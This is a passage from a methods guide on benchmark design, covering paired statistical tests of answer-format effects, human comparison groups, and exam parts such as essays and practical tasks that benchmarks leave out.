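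A paired analysis shows whether two models respond differently to the change. Suppose model X falls from 28 right answers to 24 and model Y from 26 to 25, so that they swap places. For each item, let

*d* = (X with options − X in writing) − (Y with options − Y in writing),

where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In this invented case, *d* is 1 on six items, −1 on three and 0 on the other 31. The sum is 3, which means that X lost three more items than Y. Its margin of error is

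1.96 × √(Σ*d*² − (Σ*d*)²/*n*) = 1.96 × √(9 − 9/40) = 5.8 items.

The reversal could easily be due to chance. With 40 items, one model's score would have to drop by about six items more than the other's before the team could be confident that the format affects them differently. To check the whole ranking, the team can compare the correlation between formats with the correlation between two halves of the items in the same format, after adjusting for the halves' shorter length. A lower correlation between formats would suggest that the format affects the ranking.

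#### Giving people both versions

A human comparison group makes the result much easier to interpret. Each person should answer each item in only one format, because someone who has seen the options may remember them. The team could recruit 200 people and give half of them items 1 to 20 with options and items 21 to 40 without, and give the other half the reverse. Every item would then have 100 answers in each format, and every person would answer items in both formats.

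Suppose people get 71% right with options and 58% in writing, while the models average 76% and 60% (all invented). Guessing alone would raise the people's 58% to 68.5% and the models' 60% to 70%. People therefore gain 2.5 points from the options beyond guessing, and models gain 6. If this 3.5-point difference varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 20 points, its margin of error is 1.96 × 20/√40, or about 6 points. The team could say that models gain at most about 10 points more than people from the options, but could not say that models gain more than people.

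Reusing human results from another answer format isn't safe. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images, first used two options per question, then collected new human answers for 192 items with the original options. For 9 of the 20 models, this changed which human results best matched the model's.

If the budget allows only one more version, written answers are usually more informative than "none of the others", because they don't add an option that models may have learned to avoid. Hiding the questions is cheap enough that the team should do it regardless, before recruiting anyone.

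### Essays and practical tests that the benchmark leaves out

Changing the item format provides no evidence about parts of the exam that the benchmark never imitated. According to Chandak and colleagues, Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick alternative to grading essays, and later warned that tests built on them reduced learning to finding shortcuts. Many exams still combine multiple-choice questions with essays, oral questions or practical tasks, but benchmark authors often copy only the part that is easy to grade.

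Martínez found that GPT-4 ranked far higher among bar exam candidates on the multiple-choice half than on the essays. Even a perfect imitation of the multiple-choice half could therefore have given a poor idea of GPT-4's result on the whole exam.

The omission can also change how models rank. Suppose an essay counts for 30% of the invented admissions exam. One model gets 70% on the multiple-choice questions and 40% on the essay, while another gets 66% and 70%. The first model scores higher on the imitation benchmark, but the second scores higher on the whole exam, with 67% against 61%.

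Two benchmarks from 2024 are early attempts to keep these other parts. SciEx uses free-form questions from university computer science exams, some with images, and experts graded the models' answers. MedQA-CS follows the practical exams that test medical students' clinical skills in staged encounters with patients. A model plays the student in some tasks and the examiner in others. The encounters are still only written, so they leave out skills such as physically examining a patient.

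A small team could add two or three essay questions and have experienced examiners grade a mix of essays by models and real candidates without knowing who wrote each one. So few questions would not give a precise score, but they could reveal a large gap between multiple-choice and essay performance. A team that can't do this should limit its claim to the exam's multiple-choice part and say what share of the marks that part carries.
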